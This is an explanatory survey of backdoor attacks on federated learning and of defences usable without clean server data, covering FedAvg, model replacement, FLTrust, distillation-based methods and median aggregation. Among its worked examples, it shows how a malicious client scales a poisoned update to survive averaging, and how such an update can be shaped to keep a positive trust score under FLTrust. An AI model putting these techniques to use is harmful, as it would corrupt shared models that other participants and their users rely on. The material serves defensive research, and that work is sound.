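# Removing backdoors from federated models when the server has no clean training data

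## What the server sees and what counts as having no clean data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or companies, hold and do not share. A central server coordinates the training, but it receives only trained models from the parties, not their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and used phone keyboards and photo collections as their main examples.

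The server cannot inspect the training data, so a participant can train a backdoor into its copy of the model without anyone else noticing. A backdoored model works normally until an input carries a particular signal, and then it gives the answer an attacker chose. Many methods for removing backdoors need examples that the defender knows to be clean and correctly labelled, but a federated server usually has none. Substitutes for these examples range from unlabelled public images to inputs that the server synthesises from the models themselves.

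### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, whose parameters form a long vector $w_t$. It picks $K$ participants (clients) at random and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ examples, trains the model on those examples for a few passes and sends back its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then combines the client models by federated averaging (FedAvg):

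$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

A client with twice as many examples gets twice the weight in the average. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate small datasets and averaged each pair. The average fitted the full training set better than either network alone when both had started from the same random parameters, but it was poor when they had started from different ones. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from $w_t$.

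The server cannot verify $n_k$, and a malicious client could exaggerate it. Some backdoor studies therefore give every client the same weight, $1/K$, including *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences. Others still weight clients by $n_k$, which is one reason results are hard to compare across studies.

After a round, then, the server has $K$ client models, their reported dataset sizes and a new global model. It does not know what data a client used or how the client trained. (Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual client models and reveals only their sum.)

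### How one client in ten can plant a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described backdoors for a single network that a customer obtains from an untrusted trainer. Their street-sign classifier took stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was on the sign, while its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%. The sticker is the trigger. For a patch like this one, the triggered version of an image $x$ is

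$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask that marks where the pattern goes, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A trigger need not be a patch. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, made a classifier label green cars as birds, a backdoor that works on photographs nobody has altered.

To build such a model, a malicious client changes its training objective. With $f_w$ for the classifier with parameters $w$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the objective that Fang and Chen (2023) give in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* comes, for each example, to

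$$\ell(f_w(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(f_w(x'), y_{\text{target}}) + \mu\,\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps ordinary predictions correct. The second trains the model to predict the attacker's target class when the trigger is present, and the third keeps the client's model close to the global one so that it does not stand out. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the relative weights of the terms.

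Averaging shrinks the attacker's change to the model unless the attacker scales it up to compensate. Suppose ten clients have equal weights and the current global value of one parameter is 0.50. Training has nearly converged, so the nine honest clients return values close to 0.50, and their small differences cancel out. The backdoor needs the value 0.90. If the attacker returns 0.90, the average is (9 × 0.50 + 0.90) / 10 = 0.54, which is only a tenth of the intended change. If the attacker instead returns 0.50 + 10 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 4.50, the average is 0.90.

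Scaling every parameter of an update to undo the server's averaging is called model replacement. In the notation of *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), an attacker with a backdoored model $w^*$ submits the update (the difference from $w_t$) as $\beta(w^* - w_t)$, and under equal weights $\beta = K$ cancels the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One malicious submission in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. Poisoning the training data without scaling the update failed in the same setting. In *FedDefender* (2023), a lone malicious client also failed when it did not scale its update.

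The weakness of model replacement is that it needs an unusually large update. In the example, the attacker submits 4.50 when the parameter is 0.50, and a server that limits the size of updates will shrink that change. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) therefore treats model replacement as less realistic than poisoning over many rounds. If the honest clients kept whatever value they received, ten rounds of unscaled submissions at 0.90 would raise the parameter from 0.50 to 0.76. In practice, honest clients move it part of the way back, so the attacker needs to take part often. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of all clients, had the server select clients at random, and ran the attack for 300 rounds. Under plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch worked on 58.2% of triggered images, averaged over the last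 30 rounds.

### Measuring success, and why a clean model does not score zero

The 58.2% figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A good defence lowers the ASR and leaves main-task accuracy unchanged.

The right floor for the ASR is its value for a model that nobody attacked, which is above zero. This is partly because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to the attacker's target class, so putting the trigger on all of them gives an ASR of 10% even for a perfect model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give this explanation for the 10% they measured for a failed attack, and it may also explain the ASR "close to 10%" that *FedDefender* reports for its successful defence.

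Ordinary misclassifications also count toward the attack success rate (ASR). *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 89.47% main-task accuracy and the same ASR of 2.06% under every attack, in what appears to be the baseline without an attacker. This is about what one would expect, since an error rate of 10.5%, if spread evenly over nine wrong classes, sends a little over 1% of images to each.

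The trigger itself can matter far more than either. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 patterns across 56 models that act as triggers although nobody had planted them. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet (a large photo collection) to a single class. Federated attackers can exploit the same weakness by optimising the trigger against the global model. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 for such a trigger before the attacker had poisoned anything. A defence that leaves an ASR of 60% for this trigger may therefore have removed everything the attacker planted, and checking this requires comparison with the clean model's ASR for the same trigger.

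The figure also depends on when it is measured. Robust Learning Rate is an aggregation rule that reverses updates it treats as malicious. In the BackFed tests of this rule, the fixed patch averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but reached 100% in at least one round, so a server that released the model from that round would have released a working backdoor.

### Uneven client data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution. Federated data are usually non-IID. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that specialises in one disease and so holds a different mix of cases from its neighbour. Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly.

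Experimenters usually draw each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the mixes are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* that all clients have the same mix as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, and each client holds a single class as it approaches zero. They split CIFAR-10 over 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round, the accuracy of FedAvg fell to around 35% as the data became more skewed, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data.

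Backdoor studies use values of $\alpha$ such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but the same value can produce different amounts of class imbalance depending on the convention. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, so each of ten equal classes gets $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full $\alpha$ and calls 0.5 severe imbalance. With ten equal classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution implies that two random examples from one client share a class about 70% of the time under Hsu and colleagues' convention and about 25% of the time when every class gets the full $\alpha$. For IID data, the figure is 10%.

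The Dirichlet split varies only how often each class occurs. It does not cover clients that hold the same classes but have different-looking images because they use different scanners or cameras. Both kinds of uneven data make it harder for a defender to tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a federated server is supposed to accept client models that diverge from the global one, since diverse data are the reason for training this way.

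### Why the server has no task data, and why an accuracy test would not help

Privacy is the first obstacle to collecting a clean dataset. McMahan and colleagues recommended federated learning for data that are too sensitive or too large to upload, and Huang and colleagues add that strict laws now govern how organisations collect and use data. Labels are also hard to obtain away from the device. In the phone examples, the next word a user types is the label for the text before it, and a photo gets its label when the owner shares or deletes it. A server with photos from elsewhere would have to pay people to label them, and those people could only guess what the owner would have done. Data from elsewhere would also differ from the data on phones, because people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia and their phone pictures are unlike typical pictures on Flickr.

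Dao and colleagues go further and claim that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. That seems too strong, because the operator could commission a small dataset from volunteers without touching any client's records. Some defences, such as FLTrust, assume the server has a clean set. A commissioned set might not resemble the clients' data, but that problem is separate from privacy.

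Even a perfect test set would not expose a backdoor through accuracy alone. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) formally defines the attacker's aim as a backdoored model that gives the same output as a clean one on every input without the trigger. Actual attacks come close, but this can take a lot of benign data. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a pixel-pattern backdoor, they needed 20,000 benign images in the malicious client's training, because with fewer the model classified most inputs as birds and would have failed any accuracy check. A clean set therefore helps a defender mainly to retrain a model or search it for triggers.

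### Five levels of data access

Defences differ in what they ask the server to hold. The table orders the possibilities roughly from the most demanding to the least.

| Level of access | What the server holds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clean task data | Trusted, correctly labelled examples from the clients' own task (a clean validation set) | Privacy, law and the cost of labelling |
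| Unlabelled task data | Inputs of the right kind without labels | The labels have to come from models that may contain the backdoor |
| Unlabelled public data from another domain | For example, web photos for a model that classifies medical scans | The inputs may say little about how the model behaves on its own task |
| A pretrained generator | A model that produces synthetic inputs, which somebody trained earlier | The generator depends on real data that somebody else collected |
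| The models alone | Client models and global model, with random or optimised inputs at most | The server has no outside reference for a normal input |

Proxy data is anything the server uses in place of clean task data. A generator that suits the task may be more useful than public images from a distant domain, so the order of the rows is not a strict ranking of usefulness. A generator that the server trains from the client models, without real examples, belongs in the last row.

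Only the last row is strictly data-free. DeepSight, which inspects client models for signs of a backdoor, can work under that condition. In the experiments of *Venomancer* (2024), it fed the models 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds and compared their outputs. Authors often call a method data-free even when it needs a pretrained generator or a public dataset, but such a method requires considerably more than the last row allows.

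### Filtering and purification

A server can act against a backdoor before or after it averages the client models. Filtering excludes suspect client models so that the backdoor does not enter the global model. Purification changes a model that already contains a backdoor so that the backdoor stops working. A method's name may not show which of the two it does, but a practical test is whether it can work on one backdoored model without any client models. A purification method can, whereas a filter needs client models to choose from. Aggregation rules such as the median, which limit the influence of extreme values, count as filtering because they also need client models.

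The distinction matters because filters miss some malicious models. In the BackFed tests on CIFAR-10, a filter called FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious models during the fixed-patch attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 84.2%. Multi-Krum, which keeps the client models that lie closest to one another, caught 83.0% and held the ASR to 12.2%, although Dao and colleagues had given it the expected number of malicious clients. Against a trigger that the attacker had optimised, Multi-Krum still caught 81.8% of the malicious models, but the ASR was 100%. Some of that success comes from the trigger's effect on clean models, which no filter can prevent. The rest comes from the malicious models that Multi-Krum missed. Once a backdoor is in the average, the server has to repair the global model itself. To do that, it needs some evidence of how the model should behave, which clean data normally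 provide.

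## What defences do with a clean dataset when the server has one

A clean validation set can do four jobs in a backdoor defence:

- Its labels keep the model accurate while the defender retrains it.
- Its images show which neurons ordinary inputs activate, so the defender can look for the backdoor among the others.
- The same images give trigger inversion something to work on. The defender searches for a pattern that changes the model's answer when it is added to them.
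- Accuracy on the set tells the defender how strong a repair the model can take and when to stop.

Defences need labelled images to retrain the model or measure its accuracy, but they can usually inspect activations and search for a trigger using images alone. A server without clean data therefore has more to replace for the first two uses.

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse were developed for a single model from an untrusted trainer. All three are purification methods, so a server could apply them to the global model after averaging. FLTrust works on the client updates instead.

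### Retraining on correct labels

Fine-tuning continues to train the backdoored model on clean, labelled examples. This may overwrite the backdoor, but the loss has no term for the trigger. Neurons that respond only to the trigger stay mostly inactive on clean images, so they change little. Training harder can make the model overfit a small dataset and lose accuracy.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested several defences against six attacks, giving each defence the same 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). Fine-tuning reduced the average ASR from 99.04% to 37.36% and lowered accuracy by 2.89 percentage points. The ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 9.18% for a striped pattern to 75.08% for a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Some of the benefit may have come from routine data augmentation.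 Randomly cropping a padded image leaves black edges, and Li and colleagues suggest that these looked enough like the black-and-white BadNets patch for the model to unlearn it.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) refines fine-tuning. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set and keeps this copy fixed as the teacher. The original backdoored model becomes the student and trains on the same images, but its loss also penalises differences between its attention maps and the teacher's.

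An attention map shows where in the picture a layer responds most strongly. The layer produces $C$ channels, each a grid of activations $F_i$, and the map adds up their squares:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2 .$$

With $\hat A$ for the map divided by its length, $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student, the loss on one example is

$$\ell(f_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} \big\lVert \hat A(F_T^{l}) - \hat A(F_S^{l}) \big\rVert_2 ,$$

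where $l$ runs over a few chosen layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the attention term. Li and colleagues argue that neurons involved in the backdoor receive a training signal through the combined map even when clean images do not activate them.

NAD reduced the average ASR to 7.22% and lowered accuracy by 2.66 points. With 1% of the training data, the ASR was 35.93% and accuracy fell by 4.69 points. With 20%, the ASR was close to zero.

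A weak teacher can remove a backdoor but still damage the main task, which matters for any defence that distils from an imperfect source. Against the BadNets patch, Li and colleagues also trained a teacher from scratch on the 5% of clean data, and it reached only 61.21% accuracy. The student's ASR still fell from 100% to 4.55%, but its accuracy dropped from 85.65% to 74.53%. With the usual fine-tuned teacher, the student's accuracy was 81.17%.

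### Pruning neurons that clean images leave inactive

Fine-pruning uses clean images to find dormant neurons. The defender runs the images through the network, removes the neurons in the last convolutional layer that respond least, and fine-tunes the remaining network. If the backdoor depends on neurons that only the trigger activates, pruning removes them.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that its method completely disabled most of the tested backdoors with a fixed target class. It was less successful against a traffic-sign attack that aimed for any wrong answer, cutting the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared the network to withstand pruning.

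Later comparisons were less favourable and inconsistent with each other. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) retested the three defences with 5,000 clean, labelled images and a larger network. The table gives the ASR that each study measured for two of the attacks.

| Defence | BadNets, Li and colleagues | BadNets, Pang and colleagues | Clean-label, Li and colleagues | Clean-label, Pang and colleagues |
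|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.93% | 99.21% | 99.55% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.18% | 9.70% | 75.08% | 97.14% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.73% | 32.36% | 29.88% | 60.23% |
| NAD | 4.77% | 4.67% | 9.18% | 52.74% |

Across all six attacks in the earlier study, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 67.00% and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to their small network, whose last convolutional layer has so few neurons that the same ones probably serve both the backdoor and normal classification. Extra clean data barely helped, because measuring activations more accurately is of little use when the same neurons serve both functions.

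The two results for NAD against clean-label attacks are harder to reconcile, because the later study used twice as many clean images as the earlier one's 2,500 but measured a much higher ASR. The networks differed, and the attacks may have too. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that NAD left a non-negligible ASR and reduced accuracy. Their own method, which also aligns the correlations between attention maps, did better against the six attacks they tried. The 7.22% average is therefore not a dependable estimate of how much a clean dataset helps.

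### Searching for the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used clean images to reconstruct a possible trigger. Their method takes each class $t$ in turn and looks for the smallest pattern that sends clean images to that class. In the form that Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, give for the loss, summed here over a set of clean images $D$, the problem is

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x\in D} \ell\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, t\big) + \alpha \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

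This is the stamping formula for a patch trigger, except that the defender does not know the mask $m$ or the pattern $\delta$ and has to optimise both. Here $\alpha$ is a weight, not the Dirichlet parameter. The loss term is small when the model classifies the stamped images as class $t$. The other term is the sum of the mask values, so minimising it reduces how much of the image the pattern covers. For an ordinary class, the pattern usually has to be large to override the rest of the image, but a small one is enough for the attacker's class because the model has already learned the shortcut in training.

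Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes across classes to find any that are unusually small. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of typical distance from the median that a single extreme value barely affects. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes 12, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. The median is 71 and the MAD is 6. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. The mask of size 12 is 59 below the median, or 6.6 of these units. Every other mask is within 1.5 units, so the defender would suspect the class with the mask of size 12.

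To remove the backdoor, the defender stamps the recovered pattern on clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model. Li and colleagues tested this kind of repair with triggers from MESA, a later inversion method, and with the attackers' original triggers. The attack success rate of the BadNets patch fell from 100% to under 5%, with little loss of accuracy. The repair was far less effective than NAD against the clean-label attack, so finding a trigger does not guarantee that retraining will remove the backdoor.

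The search can also miss the trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods assume a fixed pixel pattern and fail when the trigger is a change of image style. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in models nobody had attacked, and a class with an unusually small one could cause a false alarm in the outlier test.

In federated learning, the clients hold the clean images needed for this search. Zhang and colleagues therefore have honest clients invert triggers on their own data and use the results to retrain their local models, so that averaging the models weakens the backdoor. The server also rejects inputs on which the final model has low confidence. Under a patch attack that continued throughout training, they report an attack success rate of around 15%, compared with 100% in most cases for other defences. Uneven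 data limit the searches each client can run. A client with more than five images of each class in a pair can search in both directions, but one with images of only one class can search only from that class to the other.

### Choosing the strength of a repair

All of these methods have settings, which are usually chosen using clean data. In NAD, a larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but eventually harms the main task. At $\beta = 50{,}000$, the model lost more than half its accuracy. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack in their main comparison, which a server cannot do if it does not know the attack. As a practical rule, they suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

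They also recommend stopping when validation accuracy no longer improves, because a student that trains for too long starts to copy the backdoor remaining in its teacher. Both rules measure how much repair the model can tolerate, not the backdoor. A method that repairs the model without labels may still need labelled data to decide how much repair to do.

### FLTrust: scoring clients against a trusted update

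*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses a clean dataset, called the root dataset, while the server combines client updates. The root dataset has 100 labelled examples by default. A company could have employees create it, as Google did for next-word prediction by asking staff to type on its keyboard.

In each round the server trains the current global model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $g_0$. It gives the update $g_k$ of client $k$ a trust score based on the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Negative values become zero:

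$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_k\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server then rescales every client update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_k s_k\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\,g_k .$$

In this example, the model has two parameters and the server update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clients A and B are honest, and C is malicious.

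| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| C | (30, −40) | −0.28 | 0 | (3, −4) |

The weighted average is (2.18, 3.91), close to the server's own update. A plain average of the raw updates would be (11.33, −11.67), almost entirely because of C.

C would do better to submit (50, 0). Its cosine similarity with the server's update is 0.60, so the server still counts it after shrinking it to (5, 0), and the average becomes (2.90, 2.92). A malicious client that also trains on ordinary examples may well send an update that points partly in the same direction as the server's. FLTrust limits such a client's influence but does not necessarily exclude it.

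Cao and colleagues tested model replacement, with 20% of the clients scaling up backdoored updates. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg ended with an ASR of 100% and misclassified 90% of ordinary images. FLTrust had an ASR of 2% and an error rate of 18%, compared with an error rate of 16% for FedAvg without an attack. FLTrust's ASR was at most 3% on all six datasets. The ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class, so a model without the backdoor would score near zero, not 10%.

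This is weaker evidence that FLTrust stops backdoors than it looks, because FLTrust's rescaling directly undoes the attackers' scaling. Cao and colleagues designed an attack specifically against FLTrust to raise the overall error rate, but they did not test a backdoor optimised to earn a high trust score.

The root dataset can be very small. When Cao and colleagues varied it from 50 to 500 handwritten digits, 100 were enough, and more helped only slightly. A model trained on the root dataset alone misclassified 21% of the digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the server still needed the clients' updates.

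A biased root dataset is a bigger problem. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the examples from a single class, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Share from one class | Error, no attack | Error, attack designed against FLTrust | ASR, scaled backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% | 3% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% | 4% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the error rate of 90% is what a model would score on ten equally common classes by giving the same answer every time. The model has failed at its main task, and would have failed without any attacker, so its ASR of 0% is not evidence of protection. Moderate bias did little harm, however, so a commissioned dataset need not match the clients' data exactly.

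### A 2025 test against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of the scores above date from 2018 to 2022 and were measured against attackers who did not adapt to the defence. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the server's aggregation rule and sees every honest update before submitting a malicious one. They did not rerun NAD, Neural Cleanse or FLTrust, but tested a modern form of fine-tuning on federated models.

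The defence was based on super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate on a fixed schedule, including a phase with a very high rate. On federated models this often made the gradients explode and destroyed the weights, so the defence also capped the gradient size. The server had 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training data, slightly less than an average client held.

Fine-tuning alone failed when one client in 20 was malicious. The attacker scaled up its updates during training, which embedded the backdoor too deeply for a safe repair to remove, and the ASR after fine-tuning was 87.47%. Fenaux and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with a filter, reasoning that filters catch large deviations from the honest updates and fine-tuning removes the small ones that get through. The results below are for eight malicious clients in 20.

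| Filter used with fine-tuning | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum, which picks the client update closest to its neighbours | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics, which ranks client models by three distance measures | 35.51% | 79.56% |

Without any defence, the ASR was 99.99% and accuracy 84.64%. The combinations reduce the ASR greatly, but FLAME's low ASR comes with almost ten points less accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations undefeated, using an ASR of 50% as the limit. That limit is generous, since the attack still succeeds on more than a third of triggered inputs in the combination with Multi-Metrics. The result also depends on the filter, as replacing it with a limit on update size left an ASR of 67.86% with only four malicious clients.

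The defence again used clean data to decide when to stop training. In 12 combinations of filter and number of attackers, the training pass with the highest clean accuracy also had an ASR below 50%. Using more than 2,000 images brought almost no further benefit. These combined results are a harder comparison for a method without clean data than the 7.22% that NAD achieved in 2021, because the attacker was actively working against the defence.

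## Distilling client models into one on unlabelled data

A server without labels can use the client models' predictions instead. It runs unlabelled inputs through every client model, combines the predictions and trains the global model to reproduce the result. This is called ensemble distillation, where the client models together are the teacher and the global model is the student. The inputs can come from the clients' own task or from another domain, such as a public photo collection.

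Most later defences of this kind build on FedDF, which Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*. They designed it to better combine models trained on uneven data, and did not compare methods on security. Other researchers later treated FedDF as a backdoor defence.

### How FedDF combines the client models

FedAvg averages parameters, and the average of several good networks can be a poor network. In a toy problem with three classes, Lin and colleagues show that averaging two clients' networks blurs the boundaries between the classes. Averaging the networks' predictions avoids this, but the server would then have to keep every client model and run all of them for each prediction. FedDF instead trains a single model to imitate the average prediction. One round goes as follows:

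1. The server collects the client models and computes their FedAvg average. This average is the student's starting point.
2. It runs a batch of 128 unlabelled inputs through every client model and obtains a logit for each class.
3. It averages the logits over the clients and converts the averages into probabilities.
4. It runs the same batch through the student and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
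5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 10,000 batches. The student is then the new global model.

Let $f_k(x)$ be the logits of client $k$ for input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ those of the student with parameters $w$. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The teacher's and the student's probabilities are

$$p(x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\Big), \qquad q_w(x) = \sigma\big(f_w(x)\big),$$

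and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, summed over the classes $c$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_w) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\log\frac{p_c(x)}{q_{w,c}(x)} .$$

The loss uses no labels and is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The teacher weights all clients equally, whereas the starting average weights them by the dataset sizes they report. A client that exaggerates its dataset size therefore gains influence over the starting average but not over the teacher.

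FedDF worked as Lin and colleagues intended. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 40% of which took part in each round, and used images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, as the unlabelled data. With very uneven client data ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 40 passes over the local data per round, FedDF needed 39 rounds to reach 75% accuracy and FedAvg needed 325. After 100 rounds with the same network, FedDF had 71.36% accuracy and FedAvg 62.22%.

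Accuracy varied little across several real image collections and the output of a pretrained generator, but it dropped abruptly with random noise. Unlabelled images can also come from generators trained on the client models. The student did worse when the unlabelled data were much less varied than the task. On ImageNet, it fell about 6% short of the ensemble when the unlabelled images came from STL-10, which has only ten labelled classes. These results all concern ordinary inputs, and images that transfer ordinary accuracy well may have no effect on a backdoor.

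The same limit applies to the theory. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of the ensemble, which, apart from a term that depends on how much data each client has, is

$$L_{\hat{\mathcal D}}(h) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\tfrac12\, d(\mathcal D_k,\mathcal D)+\lambda_k\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the overall data distribution and $\mathcal D_k$ is client $k$'s. The first term is the training error of one model $h$ fitted to the pooled data, $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda_k$ is the lowest combined error that any single model can reach on both $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D_k$. The bound gets worse as client data become more uneven. But it covers only inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$, so an ensemble could satisfy it and still assign every triggered input to the attacker's class.

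FedDF also used some labels in these experiments. It stopped distilling when accuracy on a validation set levelled off. For a type of network that sometimes failed to train on uneven data, the server also discarded client models whose validation accuracy was no better than chance. A backdoored model would pass that check because its accuracy on ordinary inputs is normal.

### Why distillation might remove a backdoor, and why it might not

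Fang and Chen explain that FedDF came to be seen as a defence because distillation had removed backdoors from single models, as in neural attention distillation (NAD). Another argument for FedDF as a defence is that public images do not contain the attacker's trigger, and backdoored client models label images without the trigger roughly correctly. The student therefore has no training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's class, from which it could learn the backdoor.

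This argument would be fairly strong if the student started from random parameters. But FedDF's student starts from the average of the client models, which already contains whatever the malicious clients contributed. Distillation therefore has to remove an existing backdoor, and avoiding examples of the backdoor is not enough to do that.

The gradient shows why removal is difficult. For one input, the derivative of the KL loss with respect to the student's logits is

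$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial f_w(x)} = q_w(x) - p(x).$$

If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.7 and 0.3, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logits is (−0.2, 0.2), so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the second. If the two models give the same probabilities, the derivative is zero and the student doesn't change. A backdoored averaged model and its teachers may agree closely on clean images, since the attacker trained the backdoor not to affect predictions on them.

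Distillation may leave the backdoor in place even when the student and teacher disagree. Suppose a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, has an input of −3 on clean images and 5 when the trigger is present. On clean images it outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change that. Changing its outgoing weights has no effect either, because they are multiplied by zero. The gradient for all these weights is therefore zero, however much the student and teacher differ. Training on 10,000 batches of clean images would leave the weights unchanged, unless the optimiser also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights.

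Real backdoors are rarely this separate from the rest of the network. The poor results of fine-pruning on small networks suggest that the same neurons can serve both the backdoor and the main task. Distillation changes these shared neurons, which may damage the backdoor even though nothing in the loss targets it. The damage is probably greater when the client models differ a lot, because the average of their predictions is then further from the averaged model's prediction.

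In NAD, the defender fine-tuned the teacher on clean, labelled images, but FedDF's teachers have had no such repair. Even an honest client starts the round from the global model, and if that model has a backdoor, training on local images without the trigger does little to remove it.

Starting the student from random parameters would avoid the inherited backdoor, but the student would have to learn the whole task again in every round. Lin and colleagues found that starting from the average of the client models was important for the final model's quality. A compromise is to delete suspect weights from the average before distillation.

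### Replacing the mean with the median

Logits have no upper limit, so one client with extreme values can determine the teacher's answer if the server averages them. *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the median of the clients' logits for each input and class as the teacher's logit.

The table shows five clients' logits for a clean image of a handwritten 3, limited for simplicity to the classes 3 and 7. Clients A to D are honest. Client E is malicious and appears twice, once with extreme outputs and once with a backdoored model that behaves normally on clean images.

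| | Logit for 3 | Logit for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Client B | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Client C | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Client D | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Client E, extreme | 1.0 | 40.0 |
| Mean with extreme E | 5.40 | 9.04 |
| Median with extreme E | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Client E, backdoored | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Mean with backdoored E | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Median with backdoored E | 6.5 | 1.3 |

With the extreme client, E, included, the mean logits are highest for the wrong class, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of under 3%. With the median logits, the correct class gets more than 99%, almost the same as without client E.

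With the backdoored client, the mean and the median are identical and correct. Client E's logits look normal and happen to be the median for both classes. Its model might give 7 a logit of 40 on a triggered image, but the server has no such image to test it with. The median protects the teacher against wrong answers on the server's own inputs, and the backdoor causes none on those inputs.

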